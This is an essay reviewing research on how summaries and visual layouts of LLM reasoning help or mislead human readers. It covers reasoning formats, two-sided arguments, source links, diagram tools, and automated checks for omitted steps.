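Readers' preferences are a poor guide to which designs make short explanations less misleading. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. In the most popular format, which got 26 per cent of the votes, the model stated a plan and then carried it out, but participants located the planted error in only 57.1 per cent of the flawed examples. They located it in 95.5 per cent of the flawed examples that used plain step-by-step reasoning, which got 22 per cent of the votes. The gap is wide, although each accuracy figure probably rests on little more than 20 responses because the study had only 50 participants.

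Two-sided arguments have the most direct evidence in their favour, but that evidence, from Palod and colleagues' experiment, is weak. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted 46.9 per cent of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group. This was 7.3 percentage points lower than in the group with no explanation, but the margin of error was about 14 points. The prompt allowed 250 words for each side, so the two-sided arguments could also be twice as long as the one-sided ones, and any benefit might come from the extra text.

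The quality of the opposing argument also matters. In the paper's example, DeepSeek-R1 had evaluated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer consisted mostly of mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without evidence that the model had made them. A language model can produce objections like these to any answer, and they may make readers doubt a correct one. An objection based on the details of the particular case is much more useful. For the kitchen-floor claim, that might be "The policyholder was in hospital for six of the nine days, and the policy makes an exception for hospital stays." A model could write this only if it had the insurance file. With just the refusal and a summary that left out the hospital stay, it could raise only general doubts.

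### Linking the explanation to its source

A short explanation can also let readers open the passage behind each statement. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and others that used general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, both right and wrong, whereas sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test links from a summary to a long case file.

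*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research showing that people also tend to trust a model's output when it contains references, even if the sources are irrelevant or don't exist. The two findings are compatible if some people open the source and others are reassured just by seeing a reference. Warren's experiment suggests that many won't open the source if they already have a plain-language explanation.

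Chen and colleagues' diagram tool summarises each section of a trace, links each step to the original text and marks suspected errors. Sixteen people tried it on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating mistakes. No one did the task using only the plain text, so the ratings don't support the paper's claim that the tool works better than reading the trace alone. They also don't separate the value of the links from that of the error markings. In a test on 13 other traces, the tool found about 80 per cent of the errors, but only 31 per cent of the steps it marked were mistakes.

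*ReTrace* describes a similar display with summaries at several levels, and *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns an explanation into a diagram of short statements that expand when the reader points to them. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) reports that the effect of Graphionale's diagrams on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy depended on the kind of task. It also cites a study in which a model highlighted the facts from the question that supported its reasoning. The highlights helped people recognise correct answers but could also make wrong ones more persuasive, since a real passage can accompany a wrong answer.

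### Saying what was left out

Since readers rarely notice omissions, an explanation could list them. Conklin and North propose that each summary of a trace should include the number of steps it has collapsed and the disagreements that remain unresolved. They have built a prototype of their wider system and plan to test it against ordinary chat and raw reasoning. They have no results yet, so there is no evidence that such a list improves anyone's judgement.

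The list of unresolved points would probably be more useful than the count of omitted steps. A policyholder who reads "Twelve steps omitted" learns that the summary is incomplete but has no reason to look at any particular step. "Unresolved: whether days in hospital count towards the limit" would direct her to the point she needs to contest. However, the summariser can only list a disagreement it has detected. If it drops the hospital stay because it rated the stay unimportant, it may well leave it off the list for the same reason.

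A separate model could check for omissions instead. Park and colleagues found that its success depended heavily on the instructions. When given a general request to find errors, the model detected 31 per cent of the missing steps, compared with 79 per cent when the prompt described each type of error. It wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the sound explanations in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it detected 90 per cent but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. If 20 out of 100 explanations lacked an important step, the model would find about 16 of them and raise 16 false alarms with the prompt describing each type of error. With the prompt aimed at omissions, it would find 18 but raise 40 false alarms.
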